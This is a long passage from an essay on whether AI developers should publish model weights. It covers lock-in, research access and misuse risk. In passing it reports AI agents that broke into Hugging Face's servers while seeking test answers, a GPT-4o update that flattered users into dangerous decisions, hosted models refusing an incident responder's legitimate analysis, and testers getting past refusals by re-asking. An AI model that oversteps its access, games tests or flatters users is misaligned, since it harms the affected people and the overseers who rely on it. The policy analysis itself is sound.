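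The same happened with Grok 2.5. By the time anyone could download it, xAI had been selling Grok 3 for half a year. A firm that needed an advanced model in 2024 would already have signed with a hosted provider and built its software around that service. The late release gave the firm another option, but taking it now involved the cost of switching. A delay can have other lasting effects, such as research that nobody did or a law passed while only a few companies had models of that quality.

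Publishing and withholding therefore differ less than the asymmetry claim suggests. A developer cannot undo publication or most of its consequences, but releasing withheld weights later also reverses only some of the consequences of withholding them. If the delay is short and little depends on the model, almost nothing permanent happens and withholding is nearly as reversible as its defenders believe. It becomes less reversible as the delay grows and as more depends on the model.

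### What a developer needs in order to publish later

A developer can publish a model later only if it still has the weights. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o shows how outsiders can lose confidence that a developer will keep them. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and campaigned to keep the model.

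*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), follows the campaign to save GPT-4o. Campaigners first asked OpenAI to restore the model and later to publish its weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group requested a release under the Apache 2.0 licence, or at least a public promise not to delete the model. OpenAI had not replied by October. By then, one petition to keep GPT-4o available had almost 24,000 signatures, but another to open the weights for research had only 472.

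Anthropic made such a promise in November 2025. QbitAI reports that the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it has used widely inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps later publication possible but does not commit Anthropic to it, and the promise ends if the company fails or a buyer dissolves it. Storing weights costs little, so cost is a weak reason for a developer to decline to make a similar promise.

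A developer must also be free to publish, and a licensing rule such as China's draft could prevent that. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Families began suing OpenAI over GPT-4o in August 2025, and in seven more suits that November, plaintiffs alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. A company defending itself against such claims is unlikely to publish the same model's weights, because it could not correct the model afterwards.

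The lawsuits also support the case for waiting. The coalition argues that GPT-4o is safe to open because OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated it low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. The same report rated its persuasion risk one level higher, at medium. In April 2025 an update made the model flatter users so heavily that it endorsed plainly dangerous decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Use of the hosted model thus revealed a danger that the three low ratings had not covered, and OpenAI could correct it for everyone.

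Finally, whoever controls the weights must want to publish them. Old weights may reveal design choices that a company still uses in current products, and a free model may compete with its paid ones. A developer's incentive to release therefore depends on its commercial position, which years of closed control may change.

### How temporary restraint could harden

Lock-in means a state that has become too hard to leave, even if nobody would now choose it. The July 2026 letter that Microsoft published raises this worry about AI. Its signatories argue that open weights create competition among cloud services, chip makers and application developers as well as among the companies that train models. They also argue that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates "single points of failure", and that customers risk losing the knowledge they have built up with one provider. The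 letter gives no figures for these claims.

Brooks makes a similar case, using the term "digital feudalism" for an economy in which workers and small businesses must rent essential tools from a handful of companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, had gone further in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that licensing powerful models would leave full access to a small group while everyone else used restricted products. That group could then use the models to extend its power, and the public would lack comparable tools to resist.

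These warnings count against temporary withholding only if something makes the withholding last. Four mechanisms could do this, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

Revenue and feedback from a hosted model can help its provider build the next one. Engadget's *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture* reports that when OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT, it thanked users for feedback that "helped shape its successor". OpenAI also said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 drew on comments from GPT-4o users. A developer that publishes weights learns much less from people who run them privately.

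But a company's farewell note doesn't measure how much the feedback was worth. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, though Moonshot had a far smaller audience than ChatGPT. White House officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. If they are right, rivals can obtain part of a leader's advantage from its published answers. The advantage from user feedback is probably among the easier ones to undo, because a provider that loses customers also loses fresh data and much of its income.

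Leaving a provider may be expensive for customers who have built products on its model. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, then extended access while the companies negotiated. Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build* reports that the eventual settlement kept the models available but tightened the rules on how SpaceX could use them and their outputs. Developers who relied on the tool spent months uncertain about a decision they had no part in.

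Other evidence suggests that changing models can be easy. *Илон Маск подключил к Grok Bot чужие модели* (2026), a Russian-language report, describes how Musk's company began sending some requests from its Grok Bot assistant to Anthropic's Claude and other rival services. The software picks the model, and users cannot choose one themselves. The assistant also keeps users' memory and context between tasks, so the company can change models more easily than its customers can leave the assistant. Contracts or laws that give customers the right to export their data could make leaving easier without anyone publishing weights.

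Established companies can also shape the rules. Brooks notes that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for licensing and export controls on frontier models. Such rules favour providers of hosted models, who can comply far more easily than open developers. Rules that exempt small or cheap models may still discourage open developers from exceeding the size or cost limits.

However, the companies do not all push in the same direction. OpenAI later signed the July letter. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that principle alone motivated the signatories. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies that build products on other firms' models want cheaper models. Because the open-model lobby has this much money, closed developers are less likely to write the rules alone.

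Rules can also be reversed, though slowly. The US control on model weights lasted less than two years, but a law in force for a decade, with a regulator and an industry built around it, would be much harder to remove.

People outside the leading companies may lose the skill to build and adapt advanced models if they never work with them. By August 2025, according to Brooks, developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Open weights make a lot of practice possible, but that doesn't mean skill would disappear without the newest ones. Someone can learn fine-tuning on last year's model, but not how to handle abilities that only the latest models have.

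Experienced staff also leave closed companies and take their knowledge with them. Mira Murati, who presented GPT-4o to the public, left OpenAI a few months later to found Thinking Machines Lab, which published its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, QbitAI reports. If outside expertise did decay, universities and new companies would need years to rebuild it. There is less direct evidence for this loss than for the others.

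### When nobody is left to reverse the restraint

Each of these mechanisms makes a late release less useful or less likely, and together they could undermine the second premise itself. If a few companies, or one government, alone held the most capable models for several years, they could grow richer, do research faster than anyone else and gain influence over the law. Defences might meanwhile improve until the danger that justified the restraint had passed and the weights were safe to publish. But the only people able to publish them would lose by doing so, and nobody else would be strong enough to make them, so the restraint would become permanent even though the files still existed.

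This argument applies even to a developer that sincerely intends to publish when it is safe. The developer may later be sold, taken over by the state or pressured by investors, and its successors may not share that intention. An outside party that could enforce a release would solve the problem, but a premise of the argument is that concentrated control has weakened such parties.

Present conditions are far from that point. A company with open weights came close to the frontier in 2026, and the US government took Anthropic's best public model off the market with one letter. No AI company seems able to defy its own state. The suspension is less reassuring if the state might be the one to concentrate power, because it could use such a letter to decide who may use the most capable models.

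A developer that keeps one model private while rivals publish comparable ones adds very little to the concentration of power, but the effect could be large if every leading developer withheld its weights, whether by choice or by law. The lock-in argument is therefore much stronger against a general policy of withholding than against a single company's decision, and a developer deciding about its own model should not count the harm that an industry-wide ban would cause.

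Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* argues that openness about code and research may prevent a small group from capturing the benefits of advanced AI, but may also tighten the race between developers, so that a leader who pauses for safety is overtaken. Concentration gives a careful leader time to work on safety, but it gives a careless or self-interested leader the same freedom. Whether concentration or racing is the greater danger depends on who would lead and how much of the safety work requires a pause, and neither is known in advance.

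### Replies to the lock-in argument

Critics of the lock-in argument reply that the need for computing power concentrates the field whether or not weights are published. Brooks concedes that if progress continues to depend on scale, only a few wealthy firms will be able to train frontier models, and that they may share them only for a time. Running a large model is also expensive, and Digital Trends expects cloud providers and large companies to be the first to offer Kimi K3 at scale.

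The reply is right about training but less so about supply. Once a developer has published a model, any cloud company with enough hardware can sell access to it, and customers can switch between providers. Michele Catasta of Replit, a programming platform, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Open weights can let more companies compete to run models even if only a few organisations can train them. That helps a great deal with the fear of expensive subscriptions, but much less with the fear that a few organisations will decide what the next generation of AI can do.

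History also gives reason to doubt that lock-in lasts. The July letter describes how open-source programmers in the 1980s challenged companies that kept tight control of their code, and how their software came to support most of the internet. The letter uses this history to argue for openness, but the history also shows that closed control did not prevent a successful challenge. The comparison is limited because the change took many years, and because volunteers could write an operating system on ordinary computers, whereas nobody can train a frontier model that way.

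Publishing weights can also make users dependent on the publisher. Thousands of developers build on Qwen, but only Alibaba decides whether to release another Qwen model and on what terms. Meta's change of course put Llama's users in this position. Unlike customers of a closed provider, they can keep the models they have, but those models will fall behind as competitors improve.

A company can even use openness to keep rivals out. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He argued that this would discourage others from publishing similar models, and said it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email emerged in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison reproduced it. OpenAI published no open-weight language model for almost three more years, so the email is evidence of the company's motive but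 not of the effect such a release would have had. Still, it gives reason to doubt that an open release always makes a market more competitive.

Other remedies may address concentration and, unlike publication, can be changed if they turn out badly. Regulators can block a merger, or they can require a provider to serve competitors on fair terms, give researchers access to a hosted model or let customers take their data elsewhere. A rule on fair supply would have been directly relevant to the dispute over Cursor.

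These remedies are slow, however. The European Commission ordered Microsoft in 2004 to give makers of rival server software the information they needed to work with Windows, and Microsoft fought the order in court until 2007. A leading AI model may be obsolete within a year, long before a dispute of that length ends. The remedies also depend on a government that wants to use them, and a government may prefer to have only a few providers because it can easily contact them with a request.

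## Research and defensive work lost while weights are withheld

Lock-in would take years to develop, but withholding weights affects researchers and security teams much sooner, because they cannot do some of their work through a hosted model. Their loss depends on how much of that work needs these particular weights and whether the results would still be useful after a delay.

### Which work needs the weights

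For *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles read about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models. Of these, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they also read about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, then sorted the ways researchers had used models into eight kinds. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model, merging it with another, and measuring how it runs on a particular chip. Fine-tuning a model and studying its internals mostly required the weights too. Only prompting (sending a model text and examining its answers) worked equally well through hosted access.

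Researchers can learn a lot by prompting. One team used it to compare the programming ability of 26 models, open and closed. But all 129 papers in Miller and colleagues' sample that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 relied on prompting. Miller and colleagues had to search separately for papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, and they found eight.

| Work | Through hosted access | With downloaded weights |
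|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Within the provider's limits | Any method and any amount of data |
| Study of internals | Very little | Yes |
| Tests of safeguard removal | Mostly by prompting | Yes, including deliberate retraining |
| Repeating an experiment exactly | Until the provider changes or retires the model | For as long as someone keeps the file |
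| Tracing behaviour to training data | No | Often not, without the data itself |

Researchers study a model's internals by recording the numbers it computes between question and answer, or by changing some of them to see what happens. A team in Singapore did this with Llama 2 and Mistral models, locating several layers critical to safety and editing them. The models then resisted prompts meant to bypass their safeguards and still answered harmless questions well. No hosted service in the sample would have allowed that work. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted a data file of up to 512 MB and a handful of settings, and it reported only three measures of training progress. Researchers could not see what had changed inside the model or try their own training methods.

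Outsiders can't test safeguard removal while a model's weights are private, but the test is also less necessary then, because attackers can't freely retrain the model either. It matters when a developer is considering publication or fears a theft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, which requires someone to do that fine-tuning. OpenAI itself ran this test on gpt-oss, so outsiders had to trust the result until they had the weights.

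Open science involves more than published weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that research on how training data shaped a model often requires the data, or copies of the model saved during training. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither, and a closed developer that released only its weights would help this research little.

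Of the 258 papers, 67 per cent fine-tuned a model, 27 per cent examined a model's internals and 27 per cent compressed a model, with some doing more than one. Miller and colleagues had selected the papers because the research needed weights, so the percentages show what people do with open models but not how much AI research would stop without those models.

### Delayed work and lost work

Suppose a research result would be useful at a steady rate for *L* years, and withholding delays it by *d* years without changing the date at which it stops being useful. The share of its value lost is then *d*/*L*, or all of it once *d* reaches *L*. A nine-month delay costs 7.5 per cent of a result with ten useful years ahead of it, but it wipes out one that would have mattered only for the next six months. (This leaves out later work that builds on the result, which may also come late.)

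GPT-2 led to much research of lasting value. In 2021, researchers at Stanford used it to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way to adapt a model to a task using few resources while leaving a large part of its parameters unchanged. Their paper had more than 4,000 citations by the time Miller and colleagues wrote. Even if the team had been waiting for the largest GPT-2, OpenAI's staged release would have delayed them by nine months at most, and the method would have been just as useful afterwards.

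OpenAI's decision to switch off Codex, a hosted model that wrote code, did more lasting damage. OpenAI announced the decision on March 20, 2023, three days before the planned shutdown. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported that 96 computer science preprints had mentioned Codex in their abstracts since August 2021. After the shutdown, nobody would be able to repeat experiments that had used the model.

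The newsletter described 96 as an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere. But a paper can mention a model without using it. Miller and colleagues read 195 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3, and 129 of them had used the model. If the same share held for Codex, a little over 60 of the 96 papers had experiments that depended on it.

OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* suggested that the newer model was probably better at programming, while AI Snake Oil replied that it did worse in some settings. Whichever model is better, a researcher who repeats a Codex experiment on a new model and gets a different result can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

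After complaints, OpenAI agreed to let some researchers keep using Codex. They had to fill in a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last for "a limited period of time" that it did not specify. This postponed part of the loss for the people it chose. The papers' findings also remained in print, and some of their methods would work on other models, so the main loss was the chance to check the findings.

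This loss occurred because OpenAI withdrew its hosted Codex model without leaving a copy that others could run. Publishing the weights on the day Codex was retired would have prevented most of it, even though OpenAI had kept them private until then. A developer can therefore avoid this kind of loss without publishing a new model early, for example by keeping old versions online for researchers. In 2023 OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months, less time than many papers spend in review.

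### How Hugging Face came to use GLM-5.2

A security team may need a tool within days for it to be of any use. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. It wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and work out what had happened, which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and which actions were decoys.

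Hugging Face first sent this material to leading hosted models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), a later Hugging Face report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

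The company then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing developer Z.ai. It estimates that the models finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, never left the company's systems.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June (Afonin, 2026, *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*), 23 days before the attack began. If Z.ai had waited one more month, the weights would have come out three days after the attack ended, and Hugging Face would have had to choose a different model.

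Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has campaigned against restricting them, so the company had an interest in telling the story this way. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had begun its reconstruction with open-source models before the two companies' teams first spoke, but does not mention the refusals. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that David Sacks used the incident to argue that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform "without issue". Hugging Face was more careful and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

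The case is good evidence that safeguards designed for the general public can hinder a defender at a bad moment, and that running a model on the defender's own machines avoids the problem. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without GLM-5.2. People could have read the log themselves, though more slowly, and an older open-weight model might have done the job.

The refusals also had little to do with the weights being withheld. A provider can relax its safeguards for security teams whose identity it has checked, and OpenAI already had a programme for this, called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the attack and urged other defenders to apply. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, OpenAI's models might not have refused to analyse the log.

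Even with trusted access, Hugging Face would have had to send the evidence, a record full of its own credentials, to an outside firm. If it had used OpenAI's models, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents had broken in, before either company knew whose agents they were. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. A firm could do that and also enrol in a trusted-access programme.

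### Whether an older model would do

Defenders of withholding reply that most research doesn't need the newest weights. Seger and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. They wrote that its methods were still too immature to work on the largest models, so publishing those models would not yet help much.

Later evidence mostly supports this. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, examined 477 papers and posts on AI safety published between 2019 and 2025. It found that 64.4 per cent had reached their central result without any model or with models well behind the best. In another 32.9 per cent, stronger models improved the work but were not essential. Only 13, or 2.7 per cent, needed the most capable models of the day to establish their result. That share was 7.3 per cent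 among the most cited work and 8.9 per cent in research on controlling and monitoring AI systems that might misbehave.

An AI model assigned the labels. When the author checked ten by hand, five differed by one step, but none of the disagreements involved the group that needed the best models. A bigger problem is that the count covers only published work. A researcher who can't get the weights may drop the project or switch to a question that an available model can answer, and neither case would show up in the count. The 2.7 per cent therefore probably underestimates the share of projects that would benefit from the newest weights.

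The same post could identify the models used in 330 safety research papers. Of these papers, 90 per cent used open-weight models, either alongside closed ones (64.2 per cent) or alone (25.8 per cent). If every developer stopped publishing weights, this research would have to continue on models that grew older each year. As with lock-in, one developer's decision to withhold weights does far less harm.

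Even public weights may go unused. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) compared the models studied in 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models with the models available for download. The available models were 2.7 times as large as the studied ones in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024. Cost is probably one reason. In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B would cost at least $200,000, before servers and electricity. Researchers can rent processors instead, but many university groups will still choose a smaller model. A developer that publishes a very large model therefore cannot assume that academics will study its internals right away.

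Hugging Face's experience also fits the reply, since GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the log even though it was behind the best models. According to Afonin, the US government's AI evaluators judged it about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, by then an older Anthropic model.

Outside evaluators cannot answer questions about a particular new model by studying an older one. A study of last year's Llama, for example, won't show whether a company's latest model conceals some of its abilities during tests. Evaluators say companies most often refuse them access for this kind of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that they "rarely — if ever" receive a model's internals, its training data, its written reasoning or even basic documentation of how the company trained it. Developers acknowledge that they need such information to be confident in their own safeguards.

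### Researcher access as a substitute for publication

A developer could meet much of this demand by letting selected outsiders study the model under agreed conditions. It can end this access if something goes wrong, and it can still decide later whether to publish the weights.

*NNsight and NDIF* describes a service that lets researchers inspect and alter the internals of large open-weight models running on someone else's machines. Nothing technical prevents a closed developer from building something similar for its own model. Miller and colleagues explain that companies hold back because the more a service reveals, the more a competitor could learn from it.

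Companies' current offerings fall well short of that. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access programmes, covered ten, including six from OpenAI and Anthropic, and left out three others because their deadlines had passed. Several of the programmes, such as Anthropic's project credits and the University of Toronto's award of credits for Claude, help researchers pay for hosted use. This funding is valuable to researchers who want to send a model 100,000 prompts, but it doesn't let them examine the model's internals.

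Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities get more attention from developers, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they too typically receive limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so the paper proposes a set of access levels. It acknowledges that supporting outsiders with deep access takes staff time and that they could leak a company's secrets, though it calls this unlikely.

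The developer also picks the researchers. It can turn away a critic or end a project that is heading towards an embarrassing result, and applicants will know this when they choose their questions. Researchers need no such permission to study published weights. For access to substitute for publication, a developer would have to offer the model's internals as well as its answers, keep a fixed version available for years, and let someone else choose the researchers. Codex's users had none of these assurances. A developer that offers all three can fairly claim to have prevented most of the loss to research from withholding weights, but offering only credits prevents little of it.

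### Attackers use the same files

Published weights help attackers as well as researchers and defenders. In *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers advertised them as free of safeguards. Users had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The number of new models of this type rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026.

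ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and a download count doesn't distinguish criminals from hobbyists, safety researchers or automated programs that fetch the same file repeatedly. But the count shows that altered models are easy to find. People who want a model without safeguards don't need the skill to remove them, because someone else has already done it.

GLM-5.2 was useful to both attackers and defenders. The day after Hugging Face's disclosure, the US evaluators listed as a safety concern that the model's safeguards "allow assistance with agentic cyber exploit development". Afonin observes that the same permissiveness helped the people investigating the break-in. Z.ai had no way to give the model only to those investigators.

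The strength of the case for publication depends on the work. If a trusted-access programme would serve defenders almost as well, publishing the weights mainly adds to what attackers can do. Publication is harder to replace when researchers need to study a model's internals, which hardly any provider opens to outsiders, or when a company needs to analyse evidence that it cannot safely send to anyone else.

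## How long a published model stays dangerous

Attackers can keep a published model for as long as they like, so the harm from a release depends partly on how long the model stays useful to them. Supporters of publication often say that the risk soon fades because AI moves so fast. They may mean any of three things:

- Other developers publish models that are just as capable, so this one no longer makes much difference.
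- Defences improve, and attacks made with the model succeed less often.
- The ability itself becomes useless, for example because nobody still runs the software that the model could break into.

People become safer when defences improve or attackers lose a useful target, but not when rival models arrive. Suppose attackers use a published model to cause 20 units of harm a year, and a second developer then publishes a model that serves them equally well. The first model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, falls almost to zero because attackers who lost it would switch to the second. But attackers still cause 20 units of harm a year, or more if the newer model is cheaper to run.

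The rival's model matters for judging the first developer's decision. If the rival would have published four months later anyway, the first release brought the harm forward by four months and added about 7 units (20 × 4/12). The figure would be higher if the rival had built on the first developer's weights, because the first release would then have sped up the second.

### Measuring what a release adds

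Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk that remains.
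5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State what is uncertain or assumed.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years, and in February 2024 the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open-weight models for this. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long used photo-editing software to make these, and an earlier bot on the messaging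 app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But with a fine-tuned image model, someone with no technical skill could now target a particular person.

The 2024 judgement about software has dated quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *Open-weight models* that in October 2026 researchers got the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The test involved no criminals, but it makes it much harder to call the marginal risk low. The 2024 judgement had also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

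The result of an assessment depends heavily on what the assessor compares the release with. The method allows comparison with the existing situation or with a more limited release, such as hosting the same model. A new open-weight model may add little to what existing open-weight models can do, but a lot to what a well-guarded hosted version would have allowed. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compared the deliberately harmful version of gpt-oss with both open-weight and closed models.

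Comparing each release with last month's models can hide a large increase in danger, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose 20 developers publish models in turn, each raising the danger by 5 per cent. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but together they have multiplied the danger by about 2.7.

Developers can also use one another as an excuse to publish. If two of them have equally capable models ready in the same week, each can correctly say that the other would have made the ability public anyway, and so the ability becomes public.

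A developer acting alone can fairly reply to this objection that it cannot stop the others, so withholding its model would give up the benefits of publication and leave the danger nearly as high. A government that sets rules for every developer can't give the same reply. Its decision covers the whole series of releases, so it should consider the total danger they add. An assessor can show how the danger accumulates by also comparing each release with a fixed point, such as the open-weight models of two years earlier.

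Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues did not offer the six steps as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. The steps leave out the benefits of publishing and the drawbacks of not publishing, and they cover only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Publishing a model as capable as the best closed ones adds the most danger before other open-weight models catch up. The open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one, is a rough estimate of how long that takes.

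Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it, allowing for statistical error. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average lag grew to six months.

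In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

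| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, internal tests | Cybersecurity, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
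| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a steady trend. AISI found the gap in cybersecurity narrowing, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, and its estimate for general ability rose by a month. The two groups used different tests, so small differences between their estimates mean little.

Epoch gives two reasons why its general estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

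AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large gains in April 2026. Early evidence comes from Kimi K3, which British and American government testers found better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a network.

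About half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in cybersecurity, though a particular ability may take longer to spread. AISI says its result cannot be applied to other fields. The lag also depends on what closed developers do, since some open-weight developers may be catching up partly by copying closed models' outputs.

### What defenders can do in half a year

AISI describes the lag as a period of preparation. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. This is a real advantage for software, but people have to check and install the repairs.

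According to the software news site LWN, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, and his team had AI-generated reports of more than 500 possible security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A person has to confirm each one, because the models sometimes report flaws that don't exist. The kernel's security team then has to assess the flaw, prepare a fix and get it through the project's review. Clearing 500 in six months would mean handling about 19 a week, for one piece of software and assuming no new discoveries.

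A fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. It can even help attackers for a while, since the code change shows where the flaw was, as Epoch's work on Firefox demonstrated. A browser that updates itself is exposed only briefly, but a hospital may run equipment that nobody can update without taking it out of service, and six months may not be enough to replace it.

Once an ability reaches open-weight models, attackers may also be able to afford far more attempts. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model refused a few of the tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again. The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so well-defended companies would be harder to attack.

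People disagree about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. According to CBS News, the industry letter of July 2026 argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' and that open weights help them find and repair flaws. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face says that a system that stops one attack can be used to stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

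Delangue is right that good defensive software costs almost nothing to copy, but, as Papadatos points out, an organisation may take years to adopt it. Large technology companies that update their systems daily could benefit on balance from open publication, while hospitals, schools and small firms fall behind for some time.

Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) makes a different argument for tolerating publication. Alexander, a blogger who is neutral on open weights, expects closed models to stay roughly six months ahead, which would give people warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. He also thinks governments react far more strongly to small disasters than to predictions. He argues that AI will make a terrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times more effective, and that an anthrax attack that killed two people instead of one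 would be enough to make governments ban dangerous models.

Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one after models start to help a little but before they help enormously. He considers this unlikely because AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and because hacking alone would alarm governments first.

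Alexander's argument has another weakness, because publication is permanent. A ban passed after the first small attack would stop new releases, but the attacker's model would remain in circulation. His warning would come in time only if that model were too weak for a much larger attack and stayed too weak after years of fine-tuning.

### Why the danger may last or grow

People can do more with a published model over time, even though its weights stay the same. Better fine-tuning methods can bring out abilities that nobody could reach at release, as happened with Llama 3 405B. Users can also connect an old model to new tools, such as search engines or laboratory design software. The scientific knowledge it can draw on grows as well. If someone publishes the design of a more dangerous virus in 2028, a model from 2026 may be able to help a reader follow it.

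Defences are likely to take longest in biology. In the post Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei worried that capable models might help people use widely available materials to turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons quickly, whereas defending against such weapons would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. Defenders would need to develop, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine, and AI can shorten only some of that work.

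The comparison is not entirely fair to defenders. They can do much of the work before an attack happens, and some measures work against many pathogens at once. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Steph Guerra of the American research organisation RAND, describes four lines of defence:

- limits on information, including stronger safeguards in AI models
- limits on materials, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA
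- early detection of misuse
- quick response to an attack and identification of whoever was behind it

Publishing weights mainly undermines the limits on information. A person with a detailed and correct plan would still have to obtain the DNA.

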